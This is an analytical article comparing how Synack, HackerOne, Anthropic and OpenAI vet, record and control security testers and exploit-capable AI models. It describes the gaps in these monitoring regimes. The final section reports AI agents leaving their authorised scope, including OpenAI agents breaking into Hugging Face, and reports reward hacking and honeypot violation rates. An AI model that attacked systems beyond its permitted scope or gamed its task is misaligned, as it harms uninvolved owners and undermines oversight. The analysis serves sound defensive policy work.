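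The main benefit is that customer data stays on machines Synack owns, and Synack can wipe it if the customer asks. Drachnik says researchers at most other crowdsourcing companies work on their own machines, typically over a VPN, and keep control of the data they collect.

Synack can also set rules for the desktop itself. David Charlton, then its head of product strategy, described this as applying security controls directly to the "attack workstation". Such controls could block copying to an outside disk or restrict which programs run. Synack does not publish its rules, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

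Synack also provides servers for exploits that need a callback. Some attacks give no visible sign that they have worked, so the researcher makes the target contact a server elsewhere, and the arrival of that message proves success. If the researcher owned that server, the message could carry sensitive data, such as an airline's passenger data, outside Synack's infrastructure. Using Synack's servers keeps the traffic inside it.

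Synack says the workspaces ensure the protection of customer data. Humes claims only that they minimise the risk of someone taking it out, which is easier to believe. A virtual desktop can make it hard to steal a million passenger records, because the researcher would have to get a large file past whatever rules apply. But it cannot stop a researcher from using a phone to photograph an administrator's password on the screen.

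### What a packet capture shows

Full packet capture gives only a partial record of what a researcher did, because most web traffic is encrypted. For encrypted traffic, the capture shows the sender, recipient, time and size but not the content.

To read encrypted traffic, a gateway has to decrypt the researcher's request, inspect it, encrypt it again and send it on to the target. The researcher's computer has to accept the gateway in place of the real website, which usually means installing a digital certificate (a file the computer uses to verify the gateway's identity).

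Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, sells a gateway that can run with decryption on or off. With decryption on, the gateway reads requests in memory and re-encrypts them, according to Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*. With decryption off, it can inspect only unencrypted web requests but can still apply rules based on the user's identity, the address and the site's name, according to Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption (optional)*.

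Synack doesn't say in its data sheet, feature list or blog whether it decrypts traffic, but some of its statements suggest that it can see at least some content. Synack tells customers that its platform shows "what kinds of exploits are being attempted". According to Synack's *Coverage Analytics*, customers can also see what researchers are looking for and where. The data sheet says Synack uses packet capture to track, among other things, API endpoints, the addresses through which programs use a service.

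These claims are hard to explain if Synack records only encrypted traffic. If a researcher sends one encrypted request to the airline's seat-selection endpoint and another to its refund endpoint, an observer on the network normally sees two connections to the same site. Synack needs the contents of the requests to tell them apart. It could decrypt them at the gateway, and because it owns the desktops, it could install the necessary certificate without asking anyone. It could also collect the contents through software on the desktops.

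Synack probably reads some of the traffic, but this is an inference from marketing copy that doesn't specify how much Synack reads, how long it keeps the recordings, or whether anybody checks them for misconduct. Desmond says Synack captures the traffic to show customers what researchers have covered. Synack also promises "full accountability", but its descriptions of LaunchPoint include no example of a researcher it caught misbehaving.

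Watching the 1,431 hours listed on Synack's sample screen at normal speed would take one person about 36 working weeks. Software could flag suspicious moments, and the patent describes possible monitoring to detect whether a researcher is straying from the project. Synack's current product pages don't describe such a system.

Captured traffic can be informative even when its contents can't be read. If 40 gigabytes leave a booking site's database, an investigator can tell from the volume alone that this was more than a proof of concept. If the site crashes during a test, the capture can show whether a Synack researcher was connected at the time, which may clear or implicate the researcher.

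A gateway is least useful against a researcher who tests honestly and then misuses what they learned. Suppose the airline's booking software has a flaw, and fifty other airlines run the same software. A researcher could find the flaw through LaunchPoint, write an exploit from memory on their own laptop, and use it to attack the other airlines or sell it. Synack's recordings would show only a normal day's testing. They might help an investigator establish who had seen the flaw and when, but nobody would have a reason to check them until one of the other airlines noticed a break-in.

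A researcher who found the flaw and kept quiet about it would leave slightly more evidence. The packets would show them probing the search box, and someone who could read the traffic might find it odd that they filed no report. But researchers probe many things that turn out to be harmless, and a reviewer could hardly tell whether this researcher had hidden the flaw or missed it.

### HackerOne sells the recording separately

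Synack applies both vetting and the gateway to its researchers by default, while its competitor HackerOne separates the two safeguards. HackerOne tells customers that HackerOne Gateway "is available as an add-on", and a customer who buys it can require hackers to connect through it. Background checks are separate, so a HackerOne customer could have testing recorded without background checks on the hackers, or the reverse.

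HackerOne is more explicit than Synack on several points. Bozdemir and Collins's *Introducing HackerOne Gateway Internal Network Testing* advertises "logging with TLS decryption" (TLS is the usual encryption for websites). Customers can download the logs or have them sent to their own storage, and can see which researcher visited which web address. They can also pause one researcher while the others continue, whereas Synack advertises only a pause for a whole test. The airline in the earlier example would therefore have some evidence of its own and depend less on the platform's word.

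However, HackerOne's descriptions of what its gateway records differ. It told hackers that an older version would capture all their packet data, but it says the second version captures "traffic headers", the labels on the traffic, which suggests narrower collection. HackerOne promises to delete the data one year after a programme ends and to use it only for purposes such as troubleshooting, investigating incidents and improving its services. Synack lists "Testing Data History & Retention" as a feature but doesn't say how long it keeps the data.

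HackerOne also rules out keystroke logging. According to its *Gateway FAQs*, the gateway records only traffic to systems within the scope, because a split tunnel sends test traffic through the gateway and everything else over the hacker's ordinary connection.

The split tunnel protects hackers' privacy. Under the older "full tunnel" option, the gateway captured everything the computer sent, and HackerOne warned people not to log in to their bank while it was running. But the split tunnel also leaves out the traffic a suspicious customer would most want to see. If a hacker moves from the booking site to attacking a system outside the scope, that traffic goes over their ordinary connection and does not appear in the log.

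A Synack desktop should do better here, because any attack a researcher launches from it starts on Synack's machine, whether or not the target is in scope. This advantage disappears if the researcher attacks from another computer.

This kind of recording is easy to buy. HackerOne built its gateway on Cloudflare's technology, and Bugcrowd, another competitor, uses Cloudflare to log researchers' traffic in some of its engagements, according to Bugcrowd's *Accessing Targets with Cloudflare Zero Trust Client*. An organisation could hire the same supplier to record outside testers without vetting them, but it would then know very little about who was using each account, even with a good record of what the account did through the gateway.

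## Who Anthropic and OpenAI admit

Like Synack, Anthropic and OpenAI need to know who is behind an account that asks for an exploit, and both now check applicants before they loosen a model's restrictions. They mostly check companies and ask for documents, whereas Synack checks every researcher and requires an exam.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduced refusals for people who verified their identity. The pilot also offered an invitation-only route to more permissive models (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, OpenAI added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. It now calls the programme Daybreak.

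Anthropic ran two programmes from April. Project Glasswing was for the Mythos models, and the original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams fewer restrictions on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

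Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, gives these rules as of early December 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Who they are and what security work they do |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only | A record of security work, plus a statement that they run background checks |
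| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations only | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, so a higher tier brings fewer blocks but not a more capable model. Some uses, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, remain off limits to everyone.

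Anthropic tested how much each tier's safeguards block on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, and Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The generally available model's safeguards blocked every attempt on its first prompt, and the Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of 50. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as without safeguards.

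Anthropic published these figures to show that the boundaries between tiers work. They also show how much depends on whom it admits to Red Team Access. The company still blocks some acts at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but a dishonest firm that got in could apparently carry out much of an ordinary break-in without a refusal.

#### Defense Access

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and information about the person applying. Both describe their security work and accept the terms. According to Claims Journal, the tier was open to researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's current instructions for individuals don't mention having to prove one.

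Organisations must also formally state that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). They must replace their API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, the second proof must be "phishing-resistant", meaning a fake login page can't capture and reuse it, and organisations can no longer use long-lived API keys.

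#### Red Team Access

Anthropic asks for more evidence here, and the list depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one of these, in its own name:

- authority to assign CVE numbers to newly found flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for finding a CVE
- an accreditation, such as the one CREST gives to testing companies.

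Some of these credentials are much harder to get than others. CREST audits the companies it accredits, including Synack, while a CVE credit may be for one flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer can presumably ask a firm with one minor credit for a stronger credential.

A smaller firm with none of the four needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

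A company's in-house team must show that the company takes security seriously, for instance with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certificates, published research or a test report as evidence of its skill. Government teams follow the same rules but don't have to document a wider security programme.

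In-house and government teams also give the team's name, its leader's name and its approximate headcount. In its instructions, Anthropic doesn't ask these teams or testing firms for a list of members. The organisation decides which members of its approved team get access. Someone could therefore use a model that writes exploits even if Anthropic has never checked their identity.

#### Specialized Access

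Anthropic reviews every new application for this tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It expects most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, to manage with Defense Access, so running one isn't enough to qualify. Applicants must explain which authorised tests they can't carry out with Red Team Access.

Anthropic doesn't describe what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. A government could plausibly contribute intelligence that no commercial screening firm has, such as evidence that a foreign service controls a company. But a European grid operator may dislike needing a US government review before it can test its own equipment with the best tools. In October Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

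Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for the current models, so some of the organisations with the fewest restrictions were selected earlier.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a fix works. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue members on some general models but keeps its newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, under standard safeguards. Blue members get no specialised security models. Anthropic, by contrast, offers its Mythos models even to Defense members and relies on blocking to limit what those members can do with the models.

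Daybreak Red covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Its members can use the permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber and get fewer refusals from the newest general models. They need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Red is for organisations only, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have access as exceptions.

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid account. Before the identity check, the applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. The applicant must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves its holder is present. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to do the same.

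The key is a good defence against fake sites that trick researchers into typing their passwords, because it won't work there. It is less useful if an attacker controls a computer on which the researcher has already signed in, and it doesn't stop a researcher who misuses their own access. Still, Synack publishes no comparable rule for LaunchPoint, so OpenAI's requirements for individuals are stronger on this point.

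OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, contacts it to complete a "Know Your Business" check. Banks use such checks to confirm that a corporate customer exists and is what it claims to be. OpenAI then reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself, and tells it whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

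Red members must enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through their employer's system and lets the employer cut off a departing employee's access in one place. OpenAI's hardware-key rule applies only to individual applicants. In May the company let organisations state instead that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A hobbyist with Blue access may therefore face a stricter published sign-in rule than an employee of a Red firm, even though the employee can use a far more permissive model. OpenAI may well ask more of Red firms during onboarding, but it doesn't publish the details.

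### The entry checks compared

| Check | Synack | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past work | Résumé review, which some certificates and referrals let applicants skip | Description of security work; documents for Red Team | Description of security capabilities and planned work |
| Skill | Practical hacking test, or an accepted certificate for some kinds of target | No exam; certificates, CVE credits, accreditations or reports for Red Team | No exam listed |
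| Identity | Every researcher | Individual applicants; for an organisation, the business and the person applying | Individual applicants; for an organisation, the business |
| Criminal or other background check | Synack arranges one for every researcher | Organisation attests to checks for Red Team and Specialized | None listed |
| Interview | Every researcher | None listed | None listed |
| Training in the rules | Part of onboarding | None listed; applicants accept the terms | None listed; members agree to a policy on cyber abuse |
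| Sign-in | Individual logins; no published rule on a second proof for LaunchPoint | Multi-factor authentication, in phishing-resistant form for the upper tiers | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red |
| Government role | Clearances for some US federal work | US government helps review Specialized applicants | None listed |

"None listed" means the company doesn't mention the check in its public instructions. A reviewer might still call an applicant or search court records.

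#### Vetting a firm instead of a person

When a developer approves a firm, it leaves most decisions about individual users to the firm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one security professional in 1,000 would misuse an exploit-capable model and that a firm gives 40 of its staff access. If the 40 are a random sample, the chance that at least one would misuse it is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. If the firm's hiring checks keep out half of such people, the chance falls to about 2%. Confirming the firm's registration number does not change either figure.

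The business check helps against a different danger: criminals setting up a company in order to apply. Almost everyone in such a company would be a risk, and good hiring checks wouldn't help because the criminals would do the hiring. Anthropic asks for a year-old registration and evidence of past clients, which makes setting up such a company slower and more expensive. Synack needs this check less because it admits freelancers one at a time.

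A real firm also has more to lose than most freelancers, because it has contracts, a reputation and money that a court can order it to pay. It sees its employees at work every day and may notice that someone is in debt or angry long before an outside company would. But it has a reason to keep quiet about a bad employee, since it might lose access to the model if it reports one.

#### Taking the employer's word on background checks

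For the two upper tiers, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has background checks in place. Anthropic doesn't ask for the results in its instructions, so a firm that ran careless checks could make the same statement as one that ran thorough checks. Synack arranges its own checks, so it knows what they covered and what they found.

There is a practical argument for leaving background checks to employers. A company in Lisbon knows how to obtain a Portuguese police record and may already have one on file, whereas Synack has to manage checks in every country where it recruits. Anthropic also has grounds to remove a firm if the firm's statement turns out to be false. That sanction is useful, but someone has to discover the falsehood first, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it audits these statements.

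Individuals with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue don't appear to undergo a criminal-records check. Anthropic and OpenAI verify their identity and then restrict what they can do, whereas Synack runs background checks even on freelancers who test a few websites a year.

#### Certificates instead of an exam

Dropping the practical exam is a less serious weakness than it seems, because an AI developer has less reason than Synack to require skilled applicants. Synack tests skill largely because its customers want findings, and an unskilled researcher would produce few. An exploit-capable model supplies much of that skill itself.

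For Anthropic, certificates and CVE credits suggest that an applicant does security work and so has a lawful reason to ask for an exploit. They make a false story harder to sustain, though they aren't evidence of good intentions. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

A test report with the client's name blacked out fits that standard badly, because a reviewer can't call an unnamed client and any decent language model could write a convincing report of a test that never happened. An interviewer who asked the tester to explain the findings might catch a fake in ten minutes, so the lack of an interview is a more obvious loss than the lack of an exam. But interviews take staff time, and OpenAI in particular has said it wants to automate its checks.

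Evidence about a firm can also fail to reflect its current staff. The employee who earned the CVE credit may have left, and the credit doesn't show whether the people now using the model have the same experience or judgement. Synack at least tests the person who gets access, unless someone else takes the test for them.

### OpenAI's case for broad access

OpenAI's argument depends on its February prediction that many capable models, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run, would soon be widely available. If that is right, a developer that refuses defenders access delays them more than it delays attackers.

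In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to decide whom to admit using "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and to automate these decisions over time. It does not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI, in its action plan, rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations.

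The worry about selection had some basis. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A town's water company probably can't lobby the way a large bank can. With an identity check, both follow the same procedure, and neither needs to know anyone at the AI company.

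An identity check can't reveal intent, and Synack's can't either. Checking identity makes a ban easier to enforce, but it can't by itself justify giving someone an unrestricted exploit-writing tool. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it keeps its security models out of Blue. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 16, 2026) that access should be broad but should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

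OpenAI also uses less objective criteria than it argues for. For Daybreak, it considers, among other factors, the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement, and it publishes no list of qualifying evidence for Red or for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic has argued less for objective criteria but gives Red Team applicants a much more specific list, which lets a testing firm judge roughly whether it qualifies.

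### Anthropic's case for rising requirements

Anthropic starts with the harm a single user could do. In June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking ability. By October it was offering the public capable models with what *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls conservative safeguards. These block most security work, and Anthropic reserved versions with looser safeguards for people it had verified.

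Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the company's thinking about direct access. A user who can type instructions to a model can try to steer it towards harm, while one who receives only a suggested repair from a product that runs the model in the background has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic can therefore let many more people benefit from Mythos than it would trust to operate it, and reserve the demanding checks for those who need to give the instructions themselves.

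*Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's October guidance for applicants, said, "Requirements rise with the level of access." Anthropic said it also considered an organisation's legal environment, including whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to another use.

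Synack takes almost the opposite approach to government hackers and has made recruiting them a priority. Each policy makes sense for the risk the company faces. A security clearance is good evidence that someone won't steal from a US agency, but it doesn't stop their employer from using an AI model to attack another country.

Tiers let Anthropic focus its reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. A regional hospital can get Defense Access without proving that it employs penetration testers, while a firm that wants to attack a simulated banking network has to justify its request at length. A selected group can also find many vulnerabilities. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July, according to Anthropic figures in Claims Journal.

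Defenders may need more help fixing flaws than finding them, though. Todd cites Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who analyzed Anthropic's public disclosure ledger. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and only 202 were marked as fixed. These figures are separate from the Glasswing ones, and some repairs may go unrecorded. But they suggest that admitting more people who can write repairs could matter more than admitting more who can write exploits, which is an argument for a generous lower tier and a strict upper one.

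That arrangement disadvantages independent researchers most. Both companies close exploit development to individual applicants, however good they are. A new firm founded by experienced testers may have to wait a year for Anthropic's small-firm route unless it already has a CVE credit or an accreditation. Sayaan Alam got into Synack as a teenager by solving hacking labs and passing its other checks. Neither developer offers someone like him a comparable way to earn access to its most permissive models.

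## What can be seen and stopped when the tool is an AI model

Synack's gateway sits between the researcher and the target, so it can record an attack on its way there. An AI developer receives an admitted researcher's requests and supplies the model's answers, but it usually has no connection to the target.

Suppose a tester asks a model to look for flaws in an airline's booking site. The model typically can't reach the site from the developer's servers, so it writes a command, known as a tool call, and a program on the tester's computer runs it against the site. The program sends the result back, the model reads it and writes the next command, and the loop may repeat hundreds of times.

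The developer can therefore learn a lot about the test, including the site's address, the commands and the replies. It may also have the model's notes on why it tried each step, whereas Synack would have to guess the reasons from the traffic. But all of this comes through the tester's computer. If the tester says the airline has agreed to the test, the developer can't easily check, because it usually has no dealings with the airline.

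| | Synack's gateway | The AI developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's permission | A contract with the owner | Usually the user's word |
| The attack itself | Traffic to the target, as far as Synack can read it | Commands the model writes and results the user's software returns |
| Reasons for each step | The researcher's report | The user's instructions and the model's notes |
| Commands typed by hand | Visible if they cross the gateway | Invisible |
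| Work on a private laptop | Invisible | Visible if the user sends it to the model |

### A client's live network

If the airline hires a testing firm that has Red Team Access to Claude, the airline authorises the test and Anthropic separately authorises the firm's use of the model. Anthropic's basic approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and systems, so the firm needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients.

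Anthropic calls this kind of work a managed service. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. In its application, the firm explains how the service runs and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic approves the service as a whole and doesn't mention a separate approval for each client. Anthropic may not know the airline is involved until the airline's name appears in a prompt.

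OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to a firm that sells security testing to other companies. OpenAI lets Daybreak Red members test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but its onboarding guide limits Daybreak to a member's internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program, so such a firm probably has to use that program.

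During the test, Anthropic records the firm's exchanges with the model, and the airline keeps its own server logs. Neither normally sees the other's records. A gateway like LaunchPoint would also record the traffic, whether a person or the model wrote the commands.

Anthropic can refuse a request or withdraw the firm's access, and the agent then gets no further commands, but the tester can continue by hand. A gateway operator can stop both the agent and the tester by cutting the connection, at least on that route. Neither Anthropic nor the operator can stop a program already running on the airline's server.

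When the test ends, the tester still has the exploit, the notes and any data the commands returned. Anthropic's managed-service rules keep the firm from reselling raw access to the model by limiting what the client receives, but they don't require the tester to hand anything back. If the tester worked on a Synack desktop, most of this material would stay on Synack's machines.

### Open-source code on a researcher's laptop

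A researcher studying open-source software can download the code, run it on a laptop and attack their own copy. The software's licence generally allows this, so the only approval they need is the AI developer's. A gateway between researcher and target would record nothing, because both are on the same machine.

OpenAI suggests a test like this to organisations checking that their Daybreak access works. The organisation asks the model for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. In OpenAI's example of a successful run, the vulnerable copy writes a marker to prove that the attack worked, and the patched copy rejects the same input. This is good practice because the researcher learns that the fix works without putting anyone else's computer at risk.

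The exploit remains on the laptop afterwards. When OpenAI published a sample of GPT-5.5 doing the same job, the files listed included a vulnerable server, instructions and the exploit. The developer can refuse to help further, but it can't delete those files or find out who receives a copy.

The developer is still much better placed than a gateway operator to investigate an attack afterwards. If somebody attacked websites with that exploit a week later, a developer that had kept the conversations could look up which accounts had asked for something similar. Synack would have no record to search unless the researcher had done the work on one of its desktops.

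### OpenAI's own systems

A company that invites outsiders to attack its own systems with its own models can observe both how the models are used and what happens on the systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint in which the company mobilised more than 250 people and used its latest cyber models to find, validate and fix its own vulnerabilities.

If an outside firm does this kind of work, OpenAI authorises both the test and the use of the model. Because OpenAI owns the system being tested, it doesn't have to take the firm's word that the owner has given permission.

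OpenAI can also compare the model's commands with server logs. Suppose the model writes no commands between two and three in the morning, but a payroll server logs repeated break-in attempts from the tester's account during that hour. The tester may have been working by hand, or somebody may have stolen the login. OpenAI would have grounds to ask, and meanwhile could suspend the account, disconnect the server and change its passwords.

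The tester could still leave with knowledge of a flaw in software that other companies also use.

Seeing both sides doesn't guarantee control, either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI didn't own the target and couldn't disconnect it.

### Exploits that leave the gateway

A finished exploit works without the gateway or the model, and a person can copy it to a memory stick or remember it. Closing a researcher's account stops them from using that account to make more exploits, but disabling the ones they already have generally takes a fix or some other defence on the target.

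The danger depends largely on how many systems share the flaw. An exploit for a bug in the airline's own search-box code probably works nowhere else and stops working once the airline fixes it. An exploit for a common web toolkit may work on thousands of sites until each installs the update.

Someone working offline on a laptop can produce a more dangerous exploit than someone attacking a live network. An AI developer that judged requests mainly by whether the target was live would prioritize the wrong requests in such cases.

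A complete ban on taking exploits out of the researcher's workspace would also do harm. The volunteers who maintain an open-source program may need a working exploit to reproduce a flaw and check their repair. Without it, they may struggle to tell a serious report from a mistaken one.

### Anthropic's records and human reviewers

Neither developer can take back an exploit, so both depend heavily on noticing misuse while the researcher is still using the model. Anthropic does this mainly by retaining prompts and outputs so that it can detect and review misuse. It requires retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program except exempt organisations. In an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic said this helped it "detect bad actors".

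Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and by default people review the flags. Human review is valuable because much of this work is dual-use. Software may detect an exploit for a power-station controller but be unable to determine whether the power company ordered it. A reviewer could read the earlier messages, compare them with the organisation's description of its work and ask for proof of permission.

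In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported a 30-day retention period for business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That is long enough to notice a pattern of misuse in progress. It is less useful if a researcher waits two months before using an exploit, unless Anthropic flagged the conversation at the time and kept it longer.

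Anthropic has restricted the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags. For now, only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can use the programme there, presumably because it trusts them enough to do without the review.

Organisations in the two upper tiers must also attest that they have outbound network controls, which limit the outside addresses their computers can contact. Staff must work on devices that the organisation controls, and Specialized Access also requires managed devices with malware protection.

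Outbound controls are the closest thing in Anthropic's programme to Synack's gateway, but the customer runs them. Anthropic doesn't say in its application instructions how narrow the limits must be. A firm could let its testers reach only the airline's addresses during the airline's test, which would keep them and their agents from attacking anyone else directly. It could instead block only a list of known criminal servers, which would do almost nothing to enforce the test's scope.

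Anthropic also caps the number of users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Organisations may add only people from the team named in their application. An organisation that exceeds its cap in Claude Console, where companies manage their use of the model, loses access in every workspace until it is back under the cap. The caps limit how many people a firm has to supervise.

### OpenAI's address lists and automatic cut-offs

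OpenAI controls the opposite end of the connection. By default, customers can call GPT-6 Cyber through its API (the interface that programs use) only from network addresses they have allowlisted. OpenAI would reject requests from other addresses, so a thief who stole a company's key would have trouble using it from home.

The allowlist doesn't limit what the model's output can attack. An approved employee could send a request from an approved office and then use the resulting exploit against anyone. Synack's predictable address range has the same weakness.

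OpenAI also monitors API traffic for suspicious activity and can suspend access when the signals pass a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a testing firm attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI may suspend only the person involved, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

A suspension appears to last seven days unless the customer gets support staff to lift it sooner, and OpenAI admits that legitimate work will occasionally trigger a flag. A team running a 14-day test could lose half its time because a colleague's unrelated project was flagged. That is a strong reason to give each user an identifier, which would also help OpenAI trace misuse to a person.

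In *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, Johnson (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber's further safeguards include extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests high-risk behaviour.

OpenAI leaves the scope of each test to the customer. Its approval, it tells developers, "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". For agents that can take sensitive actions, it recommends that customers:

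- compare every tool call with the approved scope before running it
- deny unauthorised actions and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to approve
- enforce separate limits on files and network connections
- keep audit logs
- stop the agent if the review system fails.

In effect, OpenAI is advising its customers to build much of what Synack provides, and in some respects a stricter version, since Synack doesn't say that it checks each action against the scope before the action reaches the target. A large bank could build such a system, but a five-person testing firm might well skip it, and OpenAI would struggle to tell from its own servers whether the firm had built one.

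### Client secrets and zero data retention

A tester's prompts can contain a client's secrets, such as source code, network maps and unfixed flaws. If the AI developer keeps those prompts, it holds another copy that someone could steal. A collection of unfixed flaws from hundreds of companies would be especially useful to an attacker.

Synack's recordings carry a similar risk, but Synack's customer owns the target and has agreed to Synack's terms, whereas an AI developer's customer is often the tester. An airline that hires a testing firm may not know that its source code is in Anthropic's records, and its contract with the firm may forbid sharing the code.

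Many companies want zero data retention, or ZDR, for this reason. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. According to its data guide, ZDR keeps customer content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files.

A reviewer would want those logs after an attack, so the conflict is real. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem, which is that its existing checks for ZDR customers are run on each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several. For example, three requests may each look like routine testing but together look like preparation for a theft.

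OpenAI's proposed remedy is Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August. According to Axios, the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep the conversations. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention now generally have to run it.

This should catch some misuse that single-request checks miss. But a reviewer who sees only a signal has little evidence for deciding whether an attack was authorised. OpenAI would have to ask the customer, suspend access on suspicion or do nothing. An Anthropic reviewer with the full conversation has more evidence, but still can't confirm from it that the owner gave permission.

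Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The scheme isn't generally available as of early December. Until it is, organisations with a retention exemption for Claude's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with zero retention.

If the testing firm, as the customer, controlled the storage, confidentiality would be easier to protect because the firm could keep the airline's code in a place the airline had approved. But a dishonest firm might delete the records or refuse to hand them over. Storage that the firm pays for but can't alter for a fixed period would help, as would an agreement on when Anthropic may read the records. The airline might reasonably want a say in that agreement.

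Researchers also worry that developers will use their work for purposes other than safety. In late October, OpenAI began telling people with Daybreak Blue on personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Users objected that they could be training a competitor to their businesses.

Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The distinction between training and abuse prevention is sensible, but the original notice did not make it clear. Security researchers were likely to read the notice literally because their job is to examine what systems actually permit.

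### Training GPT-6 Cyber to stay in scope

Retention and allowlists mainly protect against users and thieves, not against an agent that leaves its scope on its own. OpenAI has tried to train GPT-6 Cyber not to do this.

Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that part of the training simulated the Hugging Face incident. Customers feared that something similar would happen while they tested their own companies, and OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions about what it should and shouldn't touch. Wallace said the company had also been working to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by violating the intent of its task. An agent does much the same thing when it breaks into a neighbouring server to finish an assignment.

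In OpenAI's honeypot test, which used deliberately easy but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber left its scope nearly eighty times less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber. If runs are independent and resemble the test, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the violation rate per run.

| Model | Violations per run | Runs before a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
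| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, without safety instructions | 0.07% | About 990 |

This is a large practical improvement. A team could complete 13 runs in an afternoon, while 990 might take a small firm months, though a company running agents around the clock would reach that number much sooner. The honeypot is also designed to invite violations, so ordinary assignments may produce fewer.

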